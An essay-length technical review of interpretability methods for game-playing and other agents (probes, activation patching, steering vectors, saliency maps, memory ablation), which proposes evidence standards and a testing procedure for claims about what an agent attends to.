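A probe uses whatever helps it predict, including activity that the network doesn't use. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban agent with the same kind of network and found that many individual *channels*, which each hold one number per square, represent moves in a particular direction. In 10,000 moments of play, they tried to make the agent change its chosen action. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using a probe of box movements. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

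Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can go wrong in this way. Suppose a linear probe predicts a number from activity along several uncorrelated directions. The weight it gives to each direction is

weight = covariance with the concept ÷ (variance + λ ÷ n),

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose a direction that the network uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the concept, while an unused direction has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction. If λ ÷ n is 0.1, they become 0.49 and 0.01.

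Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using people's birth years. They took the activity along the probe's direction for one person, inserted it while the model processed another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the first person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with an unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with a well-chosen penalty, even though the unpenalised probe predicted birth years better. They recommend choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best. They chose and evaluated the penalty on the same data, so a researcher who applies this advice to an agent should choose the penalty on some levels and test it on others.

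When steering fails, the cause may be the representation or the steering method. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a readout that predicted fairly well how committed an agent was to one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet pushing the model's internal activity towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, as often as pushing it in a random direction. No direction is known to steer this model, so the experiment lacked a positive control. *STAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that controls a robot. Inserting activity from a prompt with a different target moved the robot's action towards the one appropriate to that target in 37 of 100 cases. The paper treats this as a preliminary check and doesn't conclude that the model ignores the target information.

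### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. By looking at the activations, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer were active where the cheese was.

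Mini and colleagues tested these 11 channels with *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity recorded for another input. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the replaced part can be anything from a single neuron to a whole layer. They copied the channels' activity from one maze into another and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

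They also compared these channels with 11 others chosen at random and measured the average change in the action probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so either they also carry other information or the copying itself disturbs the network.

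Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this control by the average probability of each step along the direct route to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had these probabilities, the agent would follow a ten-step route without deviating in only 1.3% of attempts with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11. Moving the cheese itself gave better control, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

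Even when an edit changes an agent's behavior as expected, the role of the edited activity can remain unclear. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but the subtraction seems more likely to have hidden cheese at a particular location than to have weakened a goal. The agent often behaved exactly as if the cheese were absent, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect on how often the agent sought the cheese, which is also hard to explain if the vector controls the strength of a goal.

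### Redundant parts and unfamiliar activity

Removing a part and patching it can suggest opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose an agent goes left whenever two neurons' activities add up to more than 2. In one position, both are at 3. Removing either leaves the sum at 3, so the agent still goes left and neither neuron seems to matter. In another position, both are at 0 and the agent goes right. Copying either neuron's activity from the first position raises the sum to 3 and makes the agent go left, so each neuron can control the action even though neither is necessary in the first position. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that patching and removal measure generally unrelated quantities.

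Later parts of a network can also compensate for a removed part, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation in language models varies between inputs. An average over many inputs may therefore hide cases where the removed part was essential. In the Sokoban experiments, the researchers repeated the edits to the short route at every step, which gave the network less chance to return to its original plan.

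A strong edit may produce activity that the network has never encountered. Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their vectors and found that success fell when the vectors were too weak or too strong. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the vectors were weak but hurt when they were strong. They think the strong edits pushed the network's activity off-distribution. Patching reduces this risk because the inserted values come from real inputs, but combining one maze's cheese with another maze's walls can still create an unfamiliar pattern.

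### Memory

A map of the current frame leaves out what the agent remembers. Suppose one agent locates the ball entirely from the current frame, while another weights the current frame at 10% and a prediction from earlier frames at 90%. If a blur shifts the ball's apparent position by 10 pixels, the first agent's estimate moves by 10 pixels and the second's by 1. A score based on the squared change would be 100 times lower for the second agent, although both depend completely on having seen the ball.

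Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the importance of memory directly. They shrank the activity of their agents' 256-unit memory by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, while the results in Space Invaders were less clear. But they acknowledged that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. To check this, one could also shrink the signal from the current frame by 1% and see whether the memory's effect on the policy rises relative to the signal's. Even then, shrinking the whole memory couldn't show what the agent remembers.

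Taufeeque and colleagues used a more selective test. They erased what chosen channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute their activity from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that represent routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen route channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. Sokoban shows the whole board at every step, so the agent could still see every box and wall. The erasure removed a partly completed plan, which a map of the current frame cannot show.

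### Principles for inferring a mechanism

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed six principles for moving from such results to claims about mechanisms, numbered from 0 to 5:

- *Principle 0*: Ask how much the conclusion depends on the method of measurement.
- *Principle 1*: Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a circuit or a whole population, as a hypothesis.
- *Principle 2*: Distinguish information that the network represents from information that it uses.
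- *Principle 3*: Distinguish evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does.
- *Principle 4*: Find out how the parts depend on one another.
- *Principle 5*: Look for what stays the same across conditions and separately trained networks, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

Researchers need not follow the principles in order, and a study may address only some of them. Hu and colleagues support the principles with examples from neuroscience and AI, but don't test whether following them leads to fewer mistakes. Their most useful advice for interventions, given under Principle 3, is that researchers should say what operation a part performs, then predict where and when an edit will have an effect and what it will leave unchanged.

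Taufeeque and colleagues come close to this standard. They propose that the Sokoban network starts short stretches of a route at boxes and targets, and that its weights then extend these stretches one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity that travels back along a route and erases it, and competing directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, only one normally stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both routes stayed active, consistent with this suppression.

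The account also explains why the agent prefers short routes. Short routes connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the others, so the agent doesn't appear to compare their lengths. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which enabled an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 level. These results are much more specific than a drop in score, although the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

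They found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately. All five share a design that stores information square by square, which suits Sokoban, so the mechanism may not be common in other agents. Some evidence suggests that other agents also look ahead. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) summarizes a study that found that the chess program Leela's network represents good moves several turns ahead, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in certain positions.

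AI systems can now carry out part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, without showing them the findings of Bush and colleagues. The research agents recovered 8.3 of 11 findings on average. They were better at finding readable concepts than at designing interventions to test them, and they missed that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends of a route.

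## Standards of evidence for claims about what an agent attends to

Researchers have not agreed on how much evidence a claim about an agent's attention needs. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted what would happen if they strengthened a Sokoban agent's route-extending weights, then tested the prediction, but most claims based on saliency maps come with no experiment. Guidelines for related problems, combined with the tests researchers have used on agents, are enough to build a workable standard.

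### Existing guidelines

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for papers that score input features. No professional body has adopted it. Researchers who follow it name the output they are explaining, define a feature, say what replaces a missing one, disclose any clipping or smoothing of the map, and report a randomization check and at least one measure of faithfulness. This gives readers most of what they need to reproduce a map, but the checklist doesn't require a test of what the map is supposed to show about behaviour. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes an "explainability card" that describes a method and lists its scores on chosen measures. The card also doesn't cover the conclusions people draw from the method.

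Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, come closer to what is needed because they match claims to evidence. They distinguish evidence that two things vary together, that changing one changes the other, and that changing one would have altered the outcome in a particular case. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of AI models. In the main ratings, which an AI model made, 53% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The share ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models rated the same claims from a fixed prompt, so the result supports only a rough estimate of half.

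Their materials also show how hard it is to judge a claim's strength from its wording. The guide for raters lists "encodes" among the strongest claims, while the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only correlational evidence. It is safer to specify the experiment behind each claim than to rely on the verb to convey its strength.

*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* takes Bradford Hill's nine criteria for inferring causes in epidemiology and adapts them to claims that a brain lesion produces a symptom. The criteria include the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, and a gradient, meaning that more of the cause brings more of the effect. Experimental evidence is only one of the nine, which makes sense because researchers can't assign diseases or strokes to people.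 Anyone with a trained agent and a game can run experiments, so claims about what an agent attends to should require one, and the other criteria can help to judge its result.

### What each claim needs

The standard below is a proposal. It sets a separate minimum for pixel claims, feature claims and strategy claims.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What would refute it | Tests that don't bear on it |
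|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel: altering these pixels in a stated way changes the output | Making that change on new frames, and an equally large change elsewhere for comparison | The output changes no more than it does for the comparison area | Return over a whole game; agreement with human experts |
| Feature: the agent's behaviour depends on this object or property | Changing the feature in the game's state while holding the rest fixed, and measuring the action or return in several agents | Behaviour changes no more than it does for a feature the agent is known to ignore | Retraining without the feature; how convincing people find the map |
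| Strategy: the agent has learned this representation and acts on it | The evidence for the feature claim, correct predictions in new situations, and an internal edit that shifts behaviour as predicted when random edits of the same size do not | Behaviour doesn't follow the feature to new places, or a working internal edit has no effect | The brightness of the map; decoding on its own; a general drop in score |

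The weight randomization check is not in the table because it tests the saliency map. Its result neither confirms nor refutes any of the three claims.

A null result refutes a claim only if the same procedure can detect a dependence that exists. Katz and colleagues met this condition when they silenced LIP with a drug, because the same drug changed behaviour in another task. For an agent, the researcher should also state in advance how small an effect would count as no effect, since no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero.

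Joshi and colleagues treat claims about particular cases as the hardest to establish. Such claims are easy to establish when they concern the effect of pixels on an agent, because a researcher can run the same network on the same frame with and without the change. They are much harder to establish when they concern the agent's strategy. Joshi and colleagues also object to calling a part that can steer an agent "the" mechanism, because the part may not be necessary and other parts may be able to steer the agent too. To justify "the", a researcher should also remove the part and disable its likely substitutes.

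### A procedure

1. *Write down the hypothesis and the predicted effect.* Use one set of episodes to form the idea and keep another set unseen for the test. Record the feature, the edit, the direction and smallest interesting size of the effect, and something that should stay the same. This takes a few hours, and the researcher gives up the freedom to change the prediction later.
2. *Name the output.* Choose the action probabilities, the value estimate or the return, and say how to combine results across frames. Shanklin and colleagues found that such choices can reverse which of two explanations looks more faithful. This step costs nothing unless the existing maps are of the wrong output, as when someone has mapped the value estimate and wants to explain a move.
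3. *Run the weight randomization check as a filter.* If the highlight is no stronger than in networks with random weights, stop treating it as evidence of learning. The only cost is computing more maps.
4. *Edit salient features and matched non-salient ones.* Match the pairs by the number of pixels that change and by how visible the change is. Take new values from real play, and redraw every frame the agent receives. This is cheap in a game with an editable state, and may take months of programming in one without.
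5. *Include a planted cue and a null cue.* Train some agents with a cue that gives the best action and others with an identical-looking cue that is random. Reverse the cue to confirm that only the agents in the planted-cue group follow it. The cost is training these extra agents.
6. *Vary the size of the edit.* Move the ball by 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, for example. An effect that appears only with the largest edit may be general disruption. Four sizes take four times as many runs.
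7. *Repeat over independently trained agents.* Treat each agent as one observation, however many frames it contributes. In most studies this will cost the most computing time.
8. *Report the failures.* List the edits that had no effect, the predictions that were wrong and the agents that never learned to play. This adds a page to the appendix and usually makes the result look less tidy.

For the filter in step 3, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that needs few random networks. Suppose the ball receives 30% of an agent's salience. The researcher measures the ball's share in *B* copies of the network with random weights and counts the number *b* in which it is at least as high. The p-value is

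p = (1 + b) ÷ (1 + B).

If none of 20 copies scores as high as the trained agent, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparing the agent with partly trained networks. If the ball was just as salient before the agent learned to hit it, the highlight is weak evidence of how the agent now hits it.

Step 3 takes little computation. A blur map requires running the network on the original frame and 256 altered copies, so mapping 100 frames for each of 20 random networks takes about 514,000 runs. Training an agent for 40 million steps, as Atrey and colleagues did, takes at least 40 million runs.

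Beylier and colleagues come closest to step 4 in existing work, because they compare recoloured bricks with control edits of similar size. Some features have no good match. For example, a whole wall of bricks is much larger than anything else in Breakout. A researcher who can't find a comparable edit should say so and leave that feature out of the comparison.

The effect in step 6 need not rise smoothly. An agent may keep moving left until the ball has shifted past its paddle, then switch abruptly. The prediction written down in step 1 should therefore include the expected shape of the response. Bush and colleagues found that their edits to a Sokoban agent's plan worked less well when the edits were too strong, so a weaker response to the largest edit doesn't by itself count against a claim.

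Step 7 matters because more frames cannot make up for having few agents. If *A* agents each contribute *F* independent frames, the standard error of the average effect is

√(σ_A² ÷ A + σ_F² ÷ (A × F)),

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the true effect between agents and σ_F is the standard deviation between frames of one agent. Suppose these are 0.1 and 0.3. One agent with 10,000 frames gives a standard error of 0.10. Ten agents with 100 frames each give 0.033, with a tenth as many frames. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so the frames should come from separate episodes.

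Five agents are about the minimum. If an edit's effect had no consistent direction, all five would shift in the predicted direction with a probability of 1 in 32. Training five agents used to be a serious obstacle, but it is now quick in the games that Delfosse and colleagues rewrote. Someone studying a single agent, such as the one in a product, can treat its episodes as the sample, but the conclusion then covers only that agent.

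These steps are enough for a feature claim. A strategy claim also requires work inside the network, and the main resource this work needs is the researcher's time. The specific predictions that Hu and colleagues recommend require a fairly detailed theory of the network. AI research agents like those that Du and Chung tested may reduce the time needed once they are better at designing interventions.

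### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains twelve Pong agents, six against the usual opponent and six against one that stands still after its shot. One agent in each group never learns to play, which leaves ten. She decides in advance that an edit has an effect if it moves at least 0.2 of the probability from some actions to others. In separate agents with planted cues, reversing the cue meets this threshold 95% of the time, and changing the null cue does so 2% of the time. Her procedure can therefore detect real dependences with few false positives.

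She then makes 20 matched pairs of edits for each of the ten agents. In each pair, one edit changes a salient feature and the other changes a non-salient one.

| | Effect | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient feature | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Non-salient feature | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 250 | 400 |

The *hit rate* is the share of effective edits that involved salient features, which was 120 of 150, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ineffective edits that involved salient features, which was 80 of 250, or 32%. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives a highlight a Bayes factor of 2.5. The map is informative, since edits to salient features had an effect 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. However, someone who trusted every highlight would be wrong 40% of the time.

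The 80% hit rate is misleading for ordinary frames because she chose equal numbers of salient and non-salient features. If only one feature in ten is salient in practice, then among 1,000 features, 60 of the 100 salient ones would have an effect, as would 135 of the 900 non-salient ones. The map would highlight only 60 of the 195 features that matter, a hit rate of 31%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Matched pairs are good for comparing the two kinds of feature, but the researcher must weight the results by how common each kind is before reporting how much a map misses.

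The difference between 60% and 15% is 45 percentage points, but it varies from 10 points in one agent to 75 in another, with a standard deviation of 21. Treating the ten agents as the sample gives a 95% confidence interval from 30 to 60 points, so the effect is still clear. If she treated the 400 edits as independent, the interval would run from about 37 to 53 points, which would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

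She then looks at two agents whose maps differ. Agent A learned against the usual opponent, and its map highlights the opponent's paddle. Agent B learned against the stationary opponent, and its map highlights the ball. The table shows the average share of probability that each edit moves.

| | Ball moved by 8 pixels | Opponent's paddle moved by 8 pixels | One digit of the score changed |
|---|---|---|---|
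| Agent A | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

This is a double dissociation. With agent A alone, she could not rule out that moving a paddle disturbs any network more than moving a ball does. But moving the paddle hardly affects agent B, which responds strongly when the ball is moved. The maps correctly predicted which edit would matter more for each agent. She should still move both objects at once, because agent A might use the ball when the opponent's paddle gives no useful information, and she should check that the pattern holds across both groups of five.

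The brick experiment by Beylier and colleagues produced only a single dissociation. Recolouring the bricks harmed only the DQN and QR-DQN agents, and no edit harmed only the A2C and PPO agents. The DQN and QR-DQN agents might therefore be more sensitive to unfamiliar colours in general. Changes to the score display and the wall were harmless, which is evidence against this, but an edit that harmed only the A2C and PPO agents would be stronger evidence.

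The invented results support the feature claim that agent A depends on the opponent's paddle, but not yet the strategy claim that it uses that paddle to estimate the ball's height. If the strategy claim is true, raising the opponent's paddle should make agent A move its own paddle up. The network should also contain an estimate of the ball's height, and changing that estimate should redirect the agent even if the ball and the opponent's paddle stay where they are on the screen.

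### Robots and recorded data

A researcher can move a cup in front of a robot and see whether its arm follows, even though she can't restore the kitchen to exactly its earlier state. She should decide at random before each trial whether to move the cup, so that changes in lighting or battery charge don't systematically coincide with moving it. Physical trials are slow, so it makes sense to test many changes in a simulator first and repeat only the most important ones on the robot. Results from the simulator alone support claims only about the simulated robot.

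When the game or environment offers no access to its state, a researcher can edit the observation. Atrey and colleagues note that they could have made all their edits to the Breakout bricks this way, though with more effort. A careful edit would copy an object from another recorded frame and fill the gap with the real background, which looks far more natural than a blur. This can show how the agent's next action depends on the object, but not what would have happened afterwards, because the edit doesn't change the environment's state.

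Atrey and colleagues also warn that their method works poorly for repeated edits to agents with memory, since earlier edits can affect later responses. In a simulator, the researcher can save the network's memory and the game's state and restore both before each edit, but with a robot she has to restart the episode.

Claims about what an agent attends to are hardest to test when researchers have recordings of the agent but not the network that produced them. They can only look for moments that are alike except for one feature and compare the actions. Some agents occasionally choose actions at random to explore. This helps to show how actions affect the return, but not how features affect actions, because the features aren't randomized.

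*CausalXRL* (2026) fits causal graphs to 200 recorded episodes of trained agents playing games such as LunarLander and a two-player Pong. The graphs are meant to match the agents' behaviour in those episodes, and the paper states that they do not recover the agents' internal reasoning. Researchers who have only recordings should claim only that a feature predicts the agent's actions.

Atrey and colleagues suggest checking recordings for a correlation before doing an experiment. This is a sensible way to save time, but a claim can be true even when recordings show no correlation. For example, an agent that always dodges in time will show no link between how close its enemies come and how often it dies, even though its survival depends on watching them.

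### Objections

Researchers who use saliency maps only to suggest hypotheses can rightly object to a demand for causal evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend maps as an exploratory tool, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements. But 40 of the 46 claims in the 2019 survey were explanations of the agent's behaviour. An author who only wants to suggest a hypothesis can write "the agent may be aiming at the tunnel" and describe the experiment that would test it.

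Maps also differ in how useful they are for choosing which hypotheses to test. In the invented example, a researcher who tests salient features will need an average of 1.7 tests to find one with an effect. If one feature in ten is salient, a researcher who chooses features at random will need an average of 5.1. A map that doesn't reduce the number of tests has no value even for exploration, and researchers can only tell whether a map reduces it by comparing salient features with non-salient ones.

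A stronger objection is that direct interventions make the saliency map unnecessary. If someone can move the ball and watch what the agent does, it is unclear what a map highlighting the ball adds. I see little answer to this in a game with ten known objects, where editing all ten is probably better than making a map.

Saliency maps become more useful as the number of possible edits grows. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs to test for interactions, and each feature can take many values.

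A saliency map can also draw attention to a feature nobody would have thought to edit. Atrey and colleagues tested the score display in Amidar only because it was surprisingly salient, and changing it harmed the agent's play. But once a researcher has edited a feature and measured the result, the map adds almost no evidence about that feature and is useful only for helping to choose the next one to edit.

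The last objection, that an agent may not divide the world as people do, matters less for claims about features than it seems. Atrey and colleagues accept that an agent's concepts may differ from the game's variables, and Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human concepts onto unfamiliar structure. But "moving the ball changes the agent's action" can be true of a network that has no concept of a ball, just as moving a magnet turns a compass needle.

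The objection is serious for claims about strategy, but experiments can address it. If an agent has a general concept of a tunnel, it should respond similarly to tunnels in every column, and differently to a dark patch of the same size that the ball can't pass through. If it instead responds to gaps only in the four columns on the right, whether or not the ball can get through them, then "tunnel" is the wrong description. "Dark area at the upper right" is a better one, and further edits can test it too.

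Such tests can distinguish only between descriptions that predict different responses to the edits tested. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Researchers also tend to choose edits that follow human categories. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their list of objects may hide relations such as distance and speed, which are harder to label. Researchers can partly correct for this by including edits that aren't based on named objects, such as swapping random patches between real frames, and looking for large effects that no listed object explains.
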